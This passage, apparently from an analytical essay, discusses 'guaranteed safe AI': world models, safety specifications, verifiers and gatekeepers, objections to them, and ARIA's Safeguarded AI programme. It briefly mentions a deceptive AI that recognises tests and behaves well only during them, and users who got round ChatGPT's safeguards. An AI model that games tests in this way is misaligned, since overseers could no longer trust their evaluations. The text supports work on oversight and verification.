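
A person who relies on a proof must also know that the proof is about the system they are using. Someone who uses a language model over the internet can't see which program answers. Ammann lists this as an open problem, along with how to provide such assurance without revealing confidential information.

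### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of assurance to powerful general-purpose AI. They call the approach "guaranteed safe AI", and it has three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, for the AI in that world model.

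These correspond to the environment model, the unsafe set and the reachability check. But the specification can be broader than a set of unsafe states. For example, it may compare what happens with what would have happened otherwise.

Some proponents of formal proofs argue mainly that testing can't provide enough confidence that an AI is safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A deceptive AI might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. These proponents compare AI today with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the use of mathematical models, but it doesn't show that formal proofs are necessary, since engineers made bridges safer mostly without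 them.

The proposal doesn't require verifying the language model itself, because the verifier can check each output before anyone acts on it, much as the shields in the previous section do. This answers Hatfield-Dodds's objection that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools.

Hatfield-Dodds's more serious objection is that the framework only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. He would rather ask directly what could go wrong and why the safeguards would prevent it. His main example is a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro that machines for making DNA should have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. He thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

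Dalrymple and colleagues also mention a much easier goal, a machine that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the verifier mainly has to compare strings of letters and needs no model of the human body. The world model can be this simple because the narrower specification leaves out some of the harm, such as harm from a newly designed pathogen that isn't on the list.

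### Replies about the world model

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, whatever has happened before. A proof of safety for n steps then holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in 1,000, the formula gives only 37% for 1,000 steps. To reach 99%, ε must be about one in 100,000. The formula is useful only if someone can justify an ε that small, and it is hard to see what data could justify it for a new kind of AI in a changing society.

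They also argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This argument is less convincing, because an AI carrying out a plan has to predict the effects of the actions it chooses, whereas a verifier has to cover everything that might follow. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that people can't inspect. And an AI could cause great harm by mistake, without predicting anything well.

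The best reply from advocates of world models is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. Testing, for example, relies on the assumption that the system will face situations similar to those in the tests. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers testing because it seems to need no model, but it doesn't show that a useful model is available for every kind of harm.

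Human behaviour is the hardest part of the environment to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of it could be both highly accurate and easy to understand. They suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours without assigning probabilities, as in the models of the pedestrian. This works if the set is small enough. But a person who reads a chatbot's message might do almost anything next. If the model allows for every possible response, no message can be proved safe, just as no robot could enter the crossing when the pedestrian could do anything.

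On the definition of harm, proponents of this approach reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do or aim for. They expect better AI to make specifications easier to write.

### Positions in 2025 and 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop these ideas. Dalrymple, its first director, explained in the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025) why the programme had dropped its plan to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for verification. General-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. His confidence in the overall vision had not changed.

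By May 2026, the programme's aims had shifted further. Ammann, its new director, wrote that it had moved £18 million from training AI to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof. The programme had originally also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be used only behind verified "gatekeepers". She now thought timely international agreement on this was less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

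Software is a sensible place to start, because its environment is often another program whose code is available. Ammann still hopes to extend the methods to power grids, medical devices and other physical systems. She also expects that as AI does more of the proof-finding, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point when he says that the framework moves the problem. He supports using AI to write verified software, but denies that this can replace work on the safety of general AI. A few lines of code that repeatedly query a tool for the next action, and then carry it out, turn the tool into an agent.

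In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark argues that artificial general intelligence should be illegal unless it comes with at least quantitative safety bounds, much as it is illegal to sell medicines without them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives world models with formal guarantees as one example of a method for building systems that meet their specifications.

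Researchers disagree about how to build such world models. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that they must cover people's social and mental lives as well as the physical world. It also argues that engineers should build them from symbolic rules or conventional software, not neural networks, so that it is possible to prove things about them. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes instead that agents learn their models from experience and also build a symbolic abstraction that a verifier can analyse.

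*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't show that a learned model is safe, because errors at any stage, from observation to planning, can lead to unsafe decisions. For example, a model might predict nearly every trip correctly but wrongly show a short cut through a wall. A planner that looks for the fastest route would choose that short cut every time.

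Gatekeepers also have a theoretical limit, stated in the title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026). This may not matter much in practice if developers can write their programs in a form the gatekeeper can certify.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies the guaranteed safe approach to a narrower problem, agents that act through tools. A contract states the constraints, and the system checks a proof that each requested operation satisfies them before carrying it out. This needs no model of how the agent reasons, but the environment model must still include every relevant change during execution, even changes made by others. Suppose a contract requires a bank balance to stay above £100. The agent could prove that each of its payments leaves enough money, but a bank fee could still take the balance below £100. The contract's designers must therefore either stop others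 from taking money out of the account or specify how much they can take.
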